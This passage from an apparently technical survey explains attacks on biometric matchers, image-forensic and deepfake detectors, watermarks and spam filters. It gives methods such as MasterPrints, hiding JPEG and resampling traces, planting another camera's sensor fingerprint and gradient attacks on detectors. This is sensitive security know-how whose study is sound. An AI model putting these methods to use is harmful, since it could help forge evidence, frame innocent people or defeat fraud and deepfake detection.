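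A false match rate is an average, so it can hide such people. Suppose a system has 1,000 users, and one user's voice matches the records of all 999 others, while everyone else's voice matches only their own record. That makes 999 false matches in 999,000 comparisons, a respectable rate of 0.1%, even though the wolf can get into every account.

Une, Otsuka and Imai (2007), in *Wolf Attack Probability*, therefore proposed measuring the worst case. If M(s) is the share of all templates that an input s matches, then

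false match rate = average of M(s) over samples from real people

wolf attack probability = maximum of M(s) over all possible inputs

Wolves here include artificial inputs as well as people. The attacker knows the matching algorithm but has no sample from the victim. If the wolf attack probability is 1%, no wolf matches more than 1% of the templates, so an attacker needs at least 100 different wolves to match everyone.

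They applied this to a standard model of fingerprint matching, in which minutiae can occupy 400 positions and point in four directions. A template has 40 minutiae, and the matcher accepts an input if at least 25 agree in both position and direction. Ratha and colleagues had estimated in 2001 that a random list of 40 minutiae had about a 2⁻⁸⁰ chance of being accepted. Une and colleagues put a minutia in all 400 positions. Every position in the template then matches, so the attacker only needs 25 of the 40 directions to be right, each with a one in four chance. This raises the probability of acceptance to about 2⁻²¹, or roughly one in 1.7 million. If the threshold were 10 minutiae, this single input would match more than half of all templates.

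Ratha and colleagues had pointed out that a system could easily reject an input with so many minutiae. Une and colleagues accepted that this might be right, but wanted to measure the strength of the matching algorithm without additional safeguards.

Une and colleagues also found a "universal wolf", an input that matches everybody, for an algorithm that recognises people by the veins in their fingers. The algorithm labels each pixel as vein, background or ambiguous. It then counts the pixels that are vein in one image and background in the other, and divides by the total number of vein pixels in both. An image made up entirely of ambiguous pixels has a mismatch score of zero against every template, so it passes at any threshold. They had not found a universal wolf for the complete system, which first has to extract the labels from an infrared image of a finger. A designer could fix the scoring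 rule by limiting the number of ambiguous pixels, but no fix that simple removes adversarial examples from a deep network.

### MasterPrints

Fingerprint sensors on phones are often too small to capture a whole fingerprint, so the phone stores several partial prints of each finger and unlocks if a new scan matches any of them. In 2017 Roy, Memon and Ross looked for partial prints that match unusually many people, which they called MasterPrints. According to NYU Tandon's *So You Think You Can Secure Your Mobile Phone With a Fingerprint?*, Memon compared them to the PIN 1234, which is right about 4% of the time. The team counted a print as a MasterPrint if it matched at least 4% of the others in a sample. They found an average of 92 MasterPrints per 800 partial prints, but only one in 800 full prints.

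Boing Boing's *Masterprints* (2017) reproduces the main results. With five attempts and a false match rate of 0.1%, the best set of five MasterPrints matched 26.46% of users in a collection with 12 partial prints per finger. In another collection, with about 80 partial prints per finger, five MasterPrints matched 65.20% of users.

Much of this comes from the number of stored prints. If each comparison has a 0.1% chance of a false match, testing five random prints against a user's 12 stored prints takes 60 comparisons and can match at most 6% of users on average. With 80 stored prints, it takes 400 comparisons and can match up to 40%. The MasterPrints exceeded both limits, by a much larger factor in the first collection. Roy, Memon and Ross (2019) likewise attributed the vulnerability mainly to the multiple fingers and partial prints stored for each user.

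MasterPrints also matched many people partly because they often had many minutiae near the upper delta, a point where ridges meet in a triangle. Minutiae there are less useful for telling people apart.

The team found some MasterPrints among real prints and improved others by hill climbing, keeping changes that increased the number of people matched instead of the match score for one person. *Evolutionary Methods for Generating Synthetic MasterPrint Templates* (Roy, Memon and colleagues, 2018) replaced hill climbing with methods that search more widely. At a false match rate of 0.01%, this raised the success rate for five attempts from 4.72% to 17.50% on fingers that the search had not used.

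These synthetic MasterPrints were only lists of minutiae, which an attacker can't press against a sensor. Bontrager, Roy and colleagues (2017), in *DeepMasterPrints*, produced images instead. They trained a neural network to turn 100 numbers into a realistic partial fingerprint, then searched for the numbers whose fingerprint matched the most people. The 100 numbers reduce the size of the search, as Adler's eigenfaces did for faces. Each search took three days and used VeriFinger, a commercial matcher. They then tested the results on 360 other people, with 12 stored prints each and only one attempt per person:

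| False match rate | Random print, at most | VeriFinger | Bozorth3 | Innovatrics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0.12% | 1.11% | 0% | 0.83% |
| 0.1% | 1.2% | 22.50% | 2.78% | 3.61% |
| 1% | 12% | 76.67% | 31.39% | 25.28% |

The column for a random print is the false match rate multiplied by 12. On VeriFinger at a 0.1% false match rate, the DeepMasterPrint matched almost 19 times as many people as a random print would. The result at the strictest setting is weaker evidence, because 1.11% is only four people.

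The last two columns show how well the attack transfers to other matchers, because the search did not use Bozorth3 or Innovatrics. Bontrager and colleagues report that it did around 30 times better than an average fingerprint on Bozorth3. That figure seems to compare the share of people matched with the false match rate for a single comparison. After allowing for the 12 prints stored for each person, the attack did two to three times better. A DeepMasterPrint based on inked fingerprints transferred less predictably. At a false match rate of 0.1%, it matched 23.06% of people on Bozorth3 but only 0.83% on Innovatrics.

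All these experiments used stored data. Bontrager and colleagues suggested transferring their images to a fake finger, but did not make one or test a phone. A physical DeepMasterPrint would also have to pass the same live-finger checks as a gummy finger.

Researchers are still looking for master faces, which are faces that match many people. *Casting the Net! Revisiting MasterFace Impersonation Attacks* (2026) tests them at false match rates from one in 1,000 to one in 100,000. In one group of tests, lowering the false match rate by a factor of 100 reduced the attack's success by a factor of 35 to 88. The stricter threshold therefore protected more accounts, but the master faces still did better than chance.

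### One change for many images

Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2016), in *Universal adversarial perturbations*, found single patterns that make a network misclassify most of the photographs to which an attacker adds them. ("Universal" has another meaning in image forensics, where it describes attacks intended to work against a whole class of detectors.) They look for a pattern v that satisfies two conditions:

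‖v‖ ≤ ξ and P(k(x + v) ≠ k(x)) ≥ 1 − δ

Here k(x) is the network's label for image x, ξ limits the size of the pattern, and 1 − δ is the share of images it has to fool. Starting with v = 0, the algorithm works through a set of photographs:

1. Add v to the next photograph. If the label changes, move on.
2. If the label stays the same, find the smallest further change that alters it, and add that change to v.
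3. If v is now too large, replace it with the nearest pattern of the permitted size.
4. Repeat until v fools enough of the photographs.

Patterns computed from 10,000 photographs fooled six well-known networks on 77.8% to 93.7% of 50,000 new photographs, while changing each pixel by at most 10 grey levels. A pattern made for one network also fooled each of the others on at least 39% of the photographs.

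A MasterPrint and a universal perturbation are each a single pattern that affects many targets. In both cases, the attacker optimises the pattern against a sample of targets, and it then works on targets outside the sample. Both also transfer to other systems, though less well.

A MasterPrint differs from a universal perturbation in being a complete input rather than a limited change to someone else's image. It also has to match a particular account, whereas a universal perturbation succeeds if it causes any wrong label.

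The secret pattern W of a correlation watermark is a closer match. Subtracting three quarters of W removes the watermark from about 99.5% of marked images, so it is fully a universal perturbation, a single small change that reverses the detector's answer on nearly every image. It works because the detector's boundary is flat and faces the same way everywhere. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues concluded that different parts of a deep network's curved boundary are also geometrically related, which allows one pattern to cross it near many images.

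One of their side findings does have a parallel in biometrics. The classifier gave most of the altered photographs one of a few "dominant labels", which Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues suspected occupy large regions of the space of images. These labels resemble Doddington's lambs, the speakers whose records match unusually many other people's voices. But people match a lamb with their ordinary voices, whereas the photographs received the dominant labels only after the attacker had changed them.

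The remedies differ as well. Only one of 800 full prints was a MasterPrint, which suggests that a larger sensor would remove most of them. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues retrained a network on images with universal perturbations added, but a new perturbation computed for the retrained network still fooled it on 76.2% of images, compared with 93.7% before.

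## Hiding and faking the traces used in image forensics

When an edited photograph looks right, only faint statistical traces can reveal the editing. Counter-forensics, which some researchers call anti-forensics, means removing those traces or faking the ones that an untouched photograph would have. Forgers use it, but so may whistle-blowers who need to hide which camera took a picture, as Böhme and Kirchner (2012) mention in *Counter-Forensics*.

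They compare a forensic trace to a watermark that nobody embedded on purpose, which helps to explain why traces are weak. A trace is a by-product of how a camera or an editing program works, so it is not designed to survive compression and noise the way a watermark is.

Forensic tools also reduce an image to very few numbers. A brightness histogram, which counts the pixels at each grey level, has only 256 entries, however large the image. Shuffling all the pixels would turn the picture into random noise but leave the histogram unchanged. Böhme and Kirchner conclude that the more restricted an investigator's model of images is, the easier it is to find a change that the model doesn't cover.

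Investigators have to tolerate some processing too. Websites routinely shrink and compress pictures, so a forger can remove a trace with heavy compression and offer an innocent reason for it. How well this works depends on what the forger claims. In one of Böhme and Kirchner's examples, a judge ruling on a traffic accident may accept JPEG files that someone emailed to an insurance company. But if one side claims to present the camera's original raw files, any sign of JPEG compression counts against that side.

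Böhme and Kirchner call a forensic algorithm vulnerable if an attacker can find, with a reasonable amount of computation, a change for which

decide(attack(I)) ≠ decide(I)

while the image I and its altered version still show the same thing. This is close to the definition of an adversarial example, except that it limits the change in meaning, not the change in pixels. They also define a much stricter standard, borrowed from steganography. Let P₀ be the probability distribution of untouched images and P₁ that of attacked ones. An attack is ε-reliable if

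Σ P₀(I) · log(P₀(I) / P₁(I)) ≤ ε

where the sum runs over all possible images. If ε is zero, the two distributions are identical and no detector can do better than guess, including detectors that nobody has invented yet. Nobody can calculate this sum, because nobody knows the distribution of all photographs. Still, the standard suits a forger, who has to worry about the tools an investigator may use next year. An adversarial example only has to fool a particular model today.

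### What the attacker knows

Barni and colleagues sort the attacks by how much the attacker knows about the detector. An attacker who knows everything about a detector can target it directly, often with very little distortion. A universal attack requires knowing only the feature the detector measures, such as the histogram, and should defeat every detector that uses this feature, whatever its formula or threshold. Laundering requires hardly any knowledge. The attacker adds noise to the image or recompresses, resizes or filters it, hoping to destroy the traces. Attackers with partial knowledge can also build a surrogate detector.

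Forensic researchers call an attack on one known detector "targeted". In deep learning, a targeted attack aims for a particular wrong answer chosen in advance, such as "ostrich". A yes-or-no detector has only one wrong answer for a forger to seek, so the distinction between targeted and untargeted attacks disappears. "Universal" is also ambiguous, since a universal attack in forensics may change each image differently, while a universal perturbation in deep learning is the same for every image.

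Forensics researchers don't fully agree on the labels. Böhme and Kirchner class the early attacks on resampling and JPEG detectors as targeted, while Barni and colleagues class them as laundering because the attacks make little use of any knowledge of the detector. Barni and colleagues note that laundering is easier to carry out than most attacks with full knowledge and gives the attacker good control over the distortion. It has worked well even against machine-learning detectors trained on large sets of features.

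### Hiding resampling

Someone who pastes a person into a photograph usually has to resize or rotate the figure to fit. The editing program calculates new pixels from the old ones, which is called resampling. Suppose a row of pixels has brightness values 10, 20, 40 and 30. Doubling its length by linear interpolation gives 10, 15, 20, 30, 40, 35, 30. Every second pixel is exactly the average of its two neighbours, which would hardly ever happen throughout a real photograph.

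Other sizes leave subtler patterns. If the program enlarges a picture by 5%, the positions of the new pixels relative to the old ones repeat every 21 pixels. A detector predicts each pixel from its neighbours, then breaks the prediction errors down into regular waves with a Fourier transform. Resampling shows up as sharp peaks in the result. The detector can find such a faint pattern because it adds up the evidence over many repetitions while the picture's content averages out, much as a correlation detector does with a watermark.

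The same two researchers had already attacked these detectors. Kirchner and Böhme (2008), in *Hiding Traces of Resampling in Digital Images*, broke up the regular pattern with a method that treats the smooth parts of the image and the fine detail separately:

1. Separate the detail from the rest with a median filter, which replaces each pixel with the middle value of its neighbourhood.
2. Resample the detail, but shift the position of each new pixel by a small random amount. Reduce the shifts near sharp edges, where they would be visible.
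3. Resample the rest in the ordinary way, then apply a median filter to remove the regular dependencies.
4. Add the two parts together.

The random shifts resemble StirMark's distortions of watermarked pictures. In both cases, the detector depends on pixels being exactly where it expects them.

At a false alarm rate of 1%, the detector found ordinary rotation, enlargement and moderate shrinking very reliably. After the attack, it found the resampling in only 10 to 20% of cases. This helps the forger a lot but is hardly safe, because the detector still flagged attacked images at least ten times as often as untouched ones. Compared with ordinarily resampled images, the attacked images had a PSNR of 30 to 40 dB for scaling, with the most distortion when shrinking, and about 40 dB for rotation. Böhme and Kirchner suspect that the attack leaves new traces, since other detectors can recognise median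 filtering.

### Filling the gaps left by JPEG

JPEG stores the strength of each of a block's 64 frequencies as a number called a coefficient. To save space it divides each coefficient y by a step size q and rounds the result. Opening the file multiplies the rounded number by q again:

ŷ = q · round(y/q)

The recovered coefficients are therefore all multiples of q, apart from small errors that arise when the program rounds the pixels. In a made-up example with q = 5, the counts for one frequency might look like this:

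| Coefficient | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before compression | 1,000 | 800 | 640 | 512 | 410 | 328 | 262 | 210 |
| After compression | 3,880 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1,722 | 0 | 0 |

Negative coefficients have the same counts as positive ones, so the 3,880 zeros include coefficients that were originally −1 or −2. An investigator who finds such gaps in a supposedly uncompressed file knows that it was once a JPEG. The step size may also reveal which camera or program saved it.

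*Anti-Forensics of Digital Image Compression* (Stamm and Liu, 2011) fills the gaps with carefully chosen noise. The coefficients of natural images roughly follow a Laplace distribution, which peaks sharply at zero and falls by a constant factor with each step away from it. An attacker can estimate this factor from the compressed image. In the example, the peak at 10 would contain 564 coefficients. Dividing 564 by the 1,722 at 5 gives about 0.328, and since the two peaks are five steps apart, the factor per step is the fifth root of 0.328, or 0.8. From this factor, the attacker can calculate how the coefficients at 5 were probably spread before compression. Moving about 30% of them to 3, 24% to 4, 15% to 6 and 12% to 7, and leaving the other 19% at 5, restores the original counts apart from random variation.

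The average brightness of each block doesn't follow a Laplace distribution, so the attack spreads those coefficients evenly across each gap.

Stamm and colleagues tested an earlier version of the method on 244 images, using an existing program that estimates JPEG step sizes. The program still detected the earlier compression in 4% of images saved at JPEG quality 90, 7% at quality 70 and 18% at quality 50. Böhme and Kirchner think it would have detected it in nearly all the images without the attack. Stamm and colleagues did not report how often the program raises a false alarm on images that were never compressed, so some of the remaining detections may have occurred by chance. They reported the PSNR for only one image, at 41.6 dB.

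The noise restores the statistics but not the lost detail, because each coefficient gets a plausible value that is usually not its original one. In the example, the attacked image's mean squared distance from the uncompressed original is nearly twice that of the plain JPEG. Later researchers questioned both the visual quality of the results and the claim that the attack was undetectable. One of their papers, *Revealing the Traces of JPEG Compression Anti-Forensics*, examined the traces left by the noise itself.

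JPEG compression also leaves faint edges between neighbouring blocks. Stamm and colleagues removed these with a median filter and a little more noise. At a JPEG quality of 70 and above, this hid the edges from a detector better than existing methods for improving a JPEG's appearance did. A stronger setting worked on more heavily compressed pictures, but it too failed at a quality of 10. Böhme and Kirchner warn that similar methods in steganography had worked only against the measure of block edges they were designed to defeat.

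A forger can also make a picture seem to come from a different camera by removing the old JPEG traces and saving the picture again with that camera's step sizes. They would still have to make the rest of the file consistent with that camera, including the information about when and how the picture was taken.

### Copying an innocent histogram

Adjusting an image's contrast leaves gaps and peaks in its brightness histogram. If a program multiplies every brightness by 1.5 and rounds the result, the levels 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4 become 0, 2, 3, 5 and 6, leaving gaps at 1 and 4. Multiplying by 0.75 gives 0, 1, 2, 2 and 3, so two old levels land on 2 and create a peak. Stamm showed in his doctoral thesis that an investigator can use these gaps and peaks to work out how the contrast was changed. For one photograph, his program recovered the exact contrast curve and almost all of the original histogram.

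In 2010 Cao and colleagues hid the gaps and peaks that contrast adjustment leaves in an image's histogram by adding noise to the affected pixels before rounding them. The resulting images had a PSNR of about 47.5 dB relative to images with ordinary contrast adjustment. Without the attack, a detector found every adjusted image in their test, at a false alarm rate of 10% measured on 693 natural images. With the attack, the detector found none, even though it was set to flag 5% of unaltered images, which suggests that the attack made the histograms smoother than real ones.

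Cao's attack repairs the damage done by one kind of editing. In *A universal technique to hide traces of histogram-based manipulations*, Barni, Fontani and Tondi (2012) proposed a method for any editing that leaves traces in the histogram. The method searches the histograms of untouched images for one similar to the edited image's histogram, then changes the edited image's pixels as little as possible to match it.

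Take an edited image with 12 pixels and an untouched image of the same size:

| Grey level | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edited image | 2 | 0 | 4 | 0 | 4 | 2 |
| Untouched image | 1 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 1 |

Sorting the pixels of both images from dark to light and matching them in order gives the smallest total squared change. One pixel moves from 0 to 1, one from 2 to 1, three from 4 to 3 and one from 5 to 4. Six of the 12 pixels change by one grey level, for a PSNR of 51.1 dB. The histogram doesn't determine which three of the four pixels at level 4 change, so the attacker can choose those in busy areas, where viewers are least likely to notice.

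The attacker doesn't need to know what the detector calculates from the histogram, because a detector that uses only the histogram must give the same answer for any two images whose histograms match. The edited picture therefore passes whenever the untouched one would. By contrast, an adversarial example made for one neural network isn't guaranteed to fool others. Barni, Fontani and Tondi (2013), in *A Universal Attack Against Histogram-Based Image Forensics*, tested the approach against detectors of contrast enhancement and of splicing, which joins parts of different photographs.

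The guarantee doesn't apply if the investigator measures something else. For example, a detector that counts pairs of brightnesses in neighbouring pixels can still tell the two images apart, because the attack controls how many pixels have each brightness but not which pixels are next to each other.

### Faking the pattern of a camera's colour filter

Removing traces of editing isn't enough if the investigator also expects to find signs of authenticity. Most digital cameras record only one colour at each pixel, through a grid of red, green and blue filters, and calculate the other two from neighbouring pixels. An untouched photograph therefore contains regular dependencies between pixels, much like those left by resampling. Editing usually destroys these dependencies, so their absence is suspicious.

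A forger can recreate the traces of a camera's colour interpolation by discarding the colours that the camera would have calculated and calculating them again. Finding the nearest image that has the right pattern changes the edited image less. Suppose a camera records only the outer two of three pixels and fills in the middle one with their average, and editing has left the values 10, 20 and 18. Recalculating the middle pixel gives 10, 14 and 18, a total squared change of 36. The values 12, 16 and 20 also fit the pattern, with a total squared change of 24, because all three pixels share the adjustment. For a whole image this is a least-squares problem, and Kirchner and Böhme found a fast way to solve it approximately. On 1,000 images, the typical gain over simple recalculation was 1.2 dB for red and 0.9 dB for green.

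Before the attack, a threshold on the detector's score separated all the edited images from the originals. Afterwards, every edited image passed. But the faked patterns tended to score higher than real ones, probably because a real camera processes the picture further after filling in the colours. Adler's attack on biometric encryption had a similar flaw, because its images scored higher than real photographs of the target usually did. Neither attacker had any reason to stop raising the score at a normal value, so an upper limit could have caught many of the fakes. Forgers can also copy another camera's sensor fingerprint into a picture.

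### From features to pixels

The attacks described so far relied on an expert's understanding of a trace. Machine-learning detectors made such attacks harder because they could combine hundreds of features in ways that no expert had written down. In 2012 Böhme and Kirchner found it somewhat reassuring that nobody had yet published a counter-forensic attack on such a detector. They expected forgers to find it considerably harder to get several measurements right at once than to get one right.

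Gradient methods remove much of this difficulty for an attacker who knows the detector. If a classifier computes a score from a list of features, the attacker can use the gradient to work out how to change all the features together to lower the score, however many there are. Barni and colleagues explain that the attacker then has difficulty finding an image with the new features.

An attacker can easily alter an image to match a chosen histogram, because moving a pixel from one grey level to another changes exactly two entries and causes a known amount of distortion. Many stronger detectors instead count the differences between neighbouring pixels. Each pixel has several neighbours, so changing it alters several differences at once. The attacker also can't choose the differences freely, because the differences along a path around a square of four pixels must add up to zero when the path returns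 to its starting pixel. A set of features that the detector would accept may therefore not belong to any image, or only to one that looks quite different from the original.

In 2015 Marra and colleagues attacked a forgery detector by changing an image's "micro-patterns", the small local arrangements of pixels that the detector counts. They found the attack quite effective, especially when the attacker knew the detector well. Team member Fabio Roli had worked with Biggio on the 2013 evasion attacks against detectors of malicious PDFs, so he directly linked counter-forensics to adversarial machine learning.

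Two years later, Chen, Tondi and colleagues avoided the conversion from features to pixels altogether. Their target was a support vector machine that used a large set of features based on pixel differences. They estimated the effect of each pixel on the classifier's final score:

effect of pixel i ≈ f(φ(x + eᵢ)) − f(φ(x))

Here x is the image, eᵢ raises pixel i by one grey level, φ calculates the features and f is the classifier's score. The attacker only has to calculate features from images and never has to invert φ. The attack then changes the pixels that affect the score most, in whole grey levels so that saving the file doesn't undo the changes. Measuring each pixel's effect is much like reading a watermark pixel by pixel from a correlation detector's scores, but the attacker has to estimate the effects again as the image changes, because the forensic detector isn't linear.

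Chen and colleagues tested the attack on detectors of median filtering and of two kinds of contrast adjustment, and it fooled them with PSNRs between 50 and 70 dB. If every changed pixel moves by one grey level, 70 dB corresponds to changing about one pixel in 150, and 50 dB to about two in three. Kirchner and Böhme's resampling attack needed far more distortion to hide its traces, but it didn't require access to a particular classifier.

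### Neural detectors

A deep network learns its own features directly from the pixels, so an attacker can compute the gradient of its score with respect to the pixels. This makes the network convenient for investigators to train, but it also removes the obstacle that protected older detectors.

In 2017 Güera and colleagues fooled a network that identifies which camera model took a photograph. They used two standard attacks from image recognition research: the fast gradient sign method, which Goodfellow and colleagues had used on handwritten digits, and a method that changes only the few pixels with the most influence on the network's output. Both worked well. In 2018 Gragnaniello and colleagues applied the sign method to networks that detect blurring, resizing, JPEG compression and median filtering.

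These attacks had to keep working after the altered image was saved to a file, which usually rounds pixel values to whole numbers. Marra and colleagues found in 2018 that this rounding sometimes undid an attack on a camera identification network. The same year, Tondi introduced an attack that considers only whole-number pixel changes and needs the network's scores but not its weights. It fooled networks that detect median filtering, resizing and contrast adjustment.

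Forgers can also train a network to hide the traces. Barni and colleagues describe a generative adversarial network that removes the traces of median filtering. Its generator learns to produce images that a second network can't distinguish from real ones. This comes closer to Böhme and Kirchner's stricter standard, because the generator learns to imitate untouched images in general instead of crossing one detector's boundary. But the second network is only one detector, and a different one may still detect the manipulation.

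Stamm and Liu filled the gaps in the JPEG coefficients, which also removes that evidence for other detectors. A gradient attack only has to change a network's output, so the image may keep the traces that the network was supposed to find, and an older tool that measures the gaps directly might still detect them.

Detectors of generated images are just as vulnerable to attack. In 2020 Carlini and Farid attacked a network that distinguished real photographs from synthetic ones. They measured its performance by AUC, the probability that the detector rates a randomly chosen synthetic image as more likely to be synthetic than a randomly chosen real one. A perfect detector has an AUC of 1, and guessing gives 0.5. Before the attack, the network had an AUC of about 0.95 on images from nearly all the generators available at the time, although its training data came from only one of them.

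| What the attacker changes | AUC |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.95 |
| The lowest bit of each pixel, with full access to the network | 0.0005 |
| 1% of the image's area, with full access | 0.08 |
| The generator's input, by adding one fixed noise pattern, with full access | 0.17 |
| The image, without access to the network | 0.22 |

All these attacks pushed the AUC well below 0.5, so the detector would have done better with its answers reversed. Changing the lowest bit moves a pixel by at most one grey level, which gives a PSNR of at least 48.1 dB, the same as adding the watermark W in the worked example. The attack on the generator's input makes the generator produce a different picture that the detector misjudges, rather than altering a finished one. Similarly, an integrated counter-forensic attack avoids leaving a trace instead of removing it later.

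Detectors from the mid-2020s are still vulnerable to attack. In 2025 Eddoubi and colleagues published RAID, a collection of 72,000 adversarial images for testing detectors of AI-generated pictures. They took pictures from four text-to-image generators and altered them to fool seven leading detectors at once. The altered pictures also fooled detectors that had not been used to make them, and the team concluded that adversarial examples could easily deceive the best detectors of the time.

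A forger may not even need to attack a detector to evade it. *Deepfake-Eval-2024* (Chandra et al., 2025) tested openly available detectors on deepfakes that circulated online in 2024. Compared with earlier test collections, AUC fell by 50% for video, 48% for audio and 45% for images. Nobody had optimised these files against the detectors, so the drop shows a lack of robustness even without an attack on their security.

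## Attacks built on an estimate of the detector

The RAID pictures fooled detectors they weren't designed to fool. Attackers who can't inspect a detector rely on the same effect when they attack an estimate of it and hope the attack also works on the real one.

Someone attacking a watermark or a camera identification system can estimate the secret itself, which is a fixed pattern. A neural network has too many weights to estimate easily, so an attacker more often trains a model to copy its outputs. An attacker who can't query the network can instead train a model on similar data and rely on transferability, the tendency of an attack made against one model to work on another.

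If both the detector and the estimate compute weighted sums, the cosine of the angle between their weight vectors determines how well the attack works. With a cosine of c, a change computed from the estimate shifts the real score only c times as far as the best change of the same size, so the attacker needs a change 1/c times as large to get the same shift. With a cosine of 0.5, the change must be twice as large, an increase of 6 dB.

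### Averaging out a watermark

Cox and Linnartz described the averaging attack on watermarks in 1998. The attacker adds up N images that carry the same pattern u:

(x₁ + u) + … + (x_N + u) = N·u + (x₁ + … + x_N)

The watermark's part of the sum grows in proportion to N, while the noise from unrelated pictures grows only as √N. With a standard deviation of 50 grey levels per pixel, the ratio of watermark to noise is N/(50√N), or √N/50. The ratio is 1 at 2,500 images, which gave the right sign at 84% of the pixels, and 2 at 10,000 images, which gives the right sign at 98%.

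When every frame of a film carries the same watermark, the number of different scenes matters more to an attacker than the number of frames. Neighbouring frames show nearly the same picture, so summing them strengthens the picture as fast as the watermark. A two-hour film with a new shot every four seconds has 1,800 shots. Summing one frame from each gives the right sign for the watermark at about 80% of the pixels. Subtracting these signs at a strength of one grey level lowers the detector's score by about 158,000, which is enough to remove the watermark from about 86% of the frames.

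Attackers need far fewer images if they first run each one through a noise filter and add up only what the filter removed. If this reduces the standard deviation from 50 to 5 and leaves the watermark intact, 25 images work as well as 2,500 unfiltered ones.

An owner might try to spoil the average by choosing at random between two patterns, u and v. If both are equally common, the average tends towards (u + v)/2, which reveals neither pattern. Cox and Linnartz showed that the attacker can still separate them by guessing which images carry which mark, as long as the guesses are better than chance. Suppose the attacker sorts the images into two piles and gets 40% of them wrong. The averages of the two piles tend towards

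A = 0.6u + 0.4v and B = 0.4u + 0.6v

The weighted combination 3A − 2B then gives u, and 3B − 2A gives v. The weights also amplify the noise, so at this error rate the attacker needs 26 times as many images as for a single mark.

An attacker who only wants to remove the watermark doesn't need to separate the patterns. In the worked example, subtracting slightly more than (u + v)/2 takes a typical marked image below the threshold, whichever mark it carries. The PSNR is about 51.1 dB, only 3 dB lower than the 54.2 dB an attacker who knew the right pattern would get.

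Averaging still works on some recent watermarks. In 2024 Yang and colleagues tested it on twelve watermarking methods and found that it exposed those that add much the same pattern to every picture, even when the set of pictures they averaged contained several patterns. They used the extracted patterns to remove watermarks and, for some methods, to forge them.

Another way to estimate a watermark is blind source separation, which can pick out one speaker's voice from recordings of a crowded room. Malik (2009), in *Blind Watermark Estimation Attack for Spread Spectrum Watermarking*, treats marked audio as a mixture of music and watermark. The method looks for two statistically independent components, at most one of which can follow a normal distribution. It doesn't need the key, but it does need at least two channels of sound, and some of the music remains in the estimate. An attacker could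 subtract this estimate from the marked audio. Despite the paper's title, Malik used it to build a better detector, which read the hidden bits with an error rate below 1% after common distortions.

### Planting a camera's fingerprint

A camera has a sensor fingerprint because some of its pixels are slightly more sensitive to light than others. In *Sensor Noise Camera Identification*, Goljan, Fridrich and Chen call the fingerprint "essentially a spread-spectrum watermark" and say it is open to the attacks already known from watermarking. One was the copy attack, which Kutter and colleagues described in 2000. It estimates the watermark in one image and adds it to another.

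The fingerprint-copy attack does this with a camera, and can make an innocent person seem to have taken an incriminating photograph. The attacker collects photographs that the victim has posted online and estimates the fingerprint with the same formula that investigators use:

K̂ = (R₁I₁ + … + R_N I_N) / (I₁² + … + I_N²)

In this formula, I is a pixel's brightness in each photograph and R is its residual, the part that a noise filter removes. Suppose a pixel has a residual of 3 in a photograph where its brightness is 100, and a residual of 1 where its brightness is 200. The estimate is (300 + 200)/(10,000 + 40,000) = 0.01, so the pixel is about 1% too sensitive. The formula gives more weight to photographs where the pixel is bright because the fingerprint is stronger there.

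To make the forgery as convincing as possible, Goljan and colleagues then took these steps:

1. Lightly filter the noise from a photograph J taken with a different camera, to weaken that camera's fingerprint.
2. Multiply each pixel by 1 + αK̂. With α = 1, the pixel in the example would go from 150 to 151.5 before rounding.
3. Choose α so that the detector's score is about the same as for a genuine photograph of a similar scene from the victim's camera.
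4. Save the result as a high-quality JPEG.

They planted one Canon camera's fingerprint in six photographs taken with another Canon model, estimating the fingerprint from 20, 50 or 100 photographs. Before JPEG compression, the forgeries had a PSNR between 51.0 and 52.8 dB and looked identical to the originals.

The forger has to choose the fingerprint's strength carefully, because a weak one may go undetected and an unusually strong one looks suspicious. The forger must also match the JPEG settings and colour interpolation traces of the victim's camera. The estimated fingerprint contains remnants of the noise in every photograph used to make it, and the victim can use these to expose the forgery.

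The basic attack still fools a detector that checks only for the fingerprint. Geradts (2026), in *Evaluating the Robustness of PRNU Source-Camera Attribution to the Fingerprint-Copy Attack*, tested it in 100 simulations with artificial sensors, estimating each fingerprint from ten images. The detector measured how far the best match stood out from the background, with a threshold of 60. The simulated photographs scored about 0 before the attack. A bisection search found the attack strength that raised each score to 60, and the attacked images had an average PSNR of 59.2 dB. Real photographs contain compression and processing artefacts that the simulated ones lacked, so these figures may not apply to real cases.

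Geradts also describes newer attacks that use neural networks, including SpoC, which trains a generator to give an image the traces of a chosen camera model without calculating a fingerprint. SpoC fooled networks that identify camera models and networks that detect generated images, including some that the attack had not used.

### Copying a classifier

In 2005 Lowd and Meek (2005), in *Adversarial Learning*, asked how a spammer could learn enough about a filter to get past it by sending test messages and seeing which ones the filter blocked. They considered linear classifiers, which add up weighted features and compare the sum with a threshold. For features that can take any value, their algorithm works as follows:

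1. Start with one input that the classifier blocks and one that it accepts. Change the features of the blocked input to those of the accepted one, one at a time, until the answer changes. The last feature changed must have a weight other than zero.
2. Use bisection on that feature to find a point on the decision boundary. Call the feature's weight 1 or −1, depending on its direction, since multiplying all the weights and the threshold by the same positive number makes no difference to the answers.
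3. Move the feature one unit back from the boundary, on the accepted side.
4. From there, change each of the other features on its own until the answer flips. A feature that has to move a distance t has a weight of 1/t, with a minus sign if it has to move down.

Suppose the filter computes 2a + 4b − c and blocks anything above 10. The point a = 1, b = 2, c = 0 lies on the boundary. Reducing a to 0 lowers the score by 2. To return to the boundary, the attacker must raise a by 1, raise b by 0.5 or lower c by 2. The reciprocals of these changes give the recovered weights 1, 2 and −0.5, which are the true weights divided by 2.

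This attack recovers the size of each weight as well as its sign, whereas Cox and Linnartz's pixel-by-pixel attack needed only the signs. Quiring and colleagues see an even closer match in a watermark attack that El Choubassi and Moulin published in 2005, the same year as Lowd and Meek's paper.

Lowd and Meek wanted to find the successful change with the lowest penalty, which did not require a complete copy of the filter. If the penalty is the sum of the changes to the features, the spammer should change only the feature with the highest weight relative to its penalty. In the example, that is b if all changes carry the same penalty. A watermark attacker who measures damage by PSNR should instead spread the change over every pixel, because PSNR squares the changes, which makes one large change count much more than many small ones.

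Real spam filters often record only whether a word is present. Lowd and Meek proved that deciding whether a given word can ever affect the answer is then NP-complete, so no known method can solve every case efficiently. An attacker can still find an accepted message with at most twice the minimum number of changes. The method starts from any accepted message, undoes every unnecessary change, and replaces two changes with a different one wherever possible. On filters trained on 500,000 Hotmail messages, Lowd and Meek found that a list of 1,000 words worked almost as well as one of 23,000.

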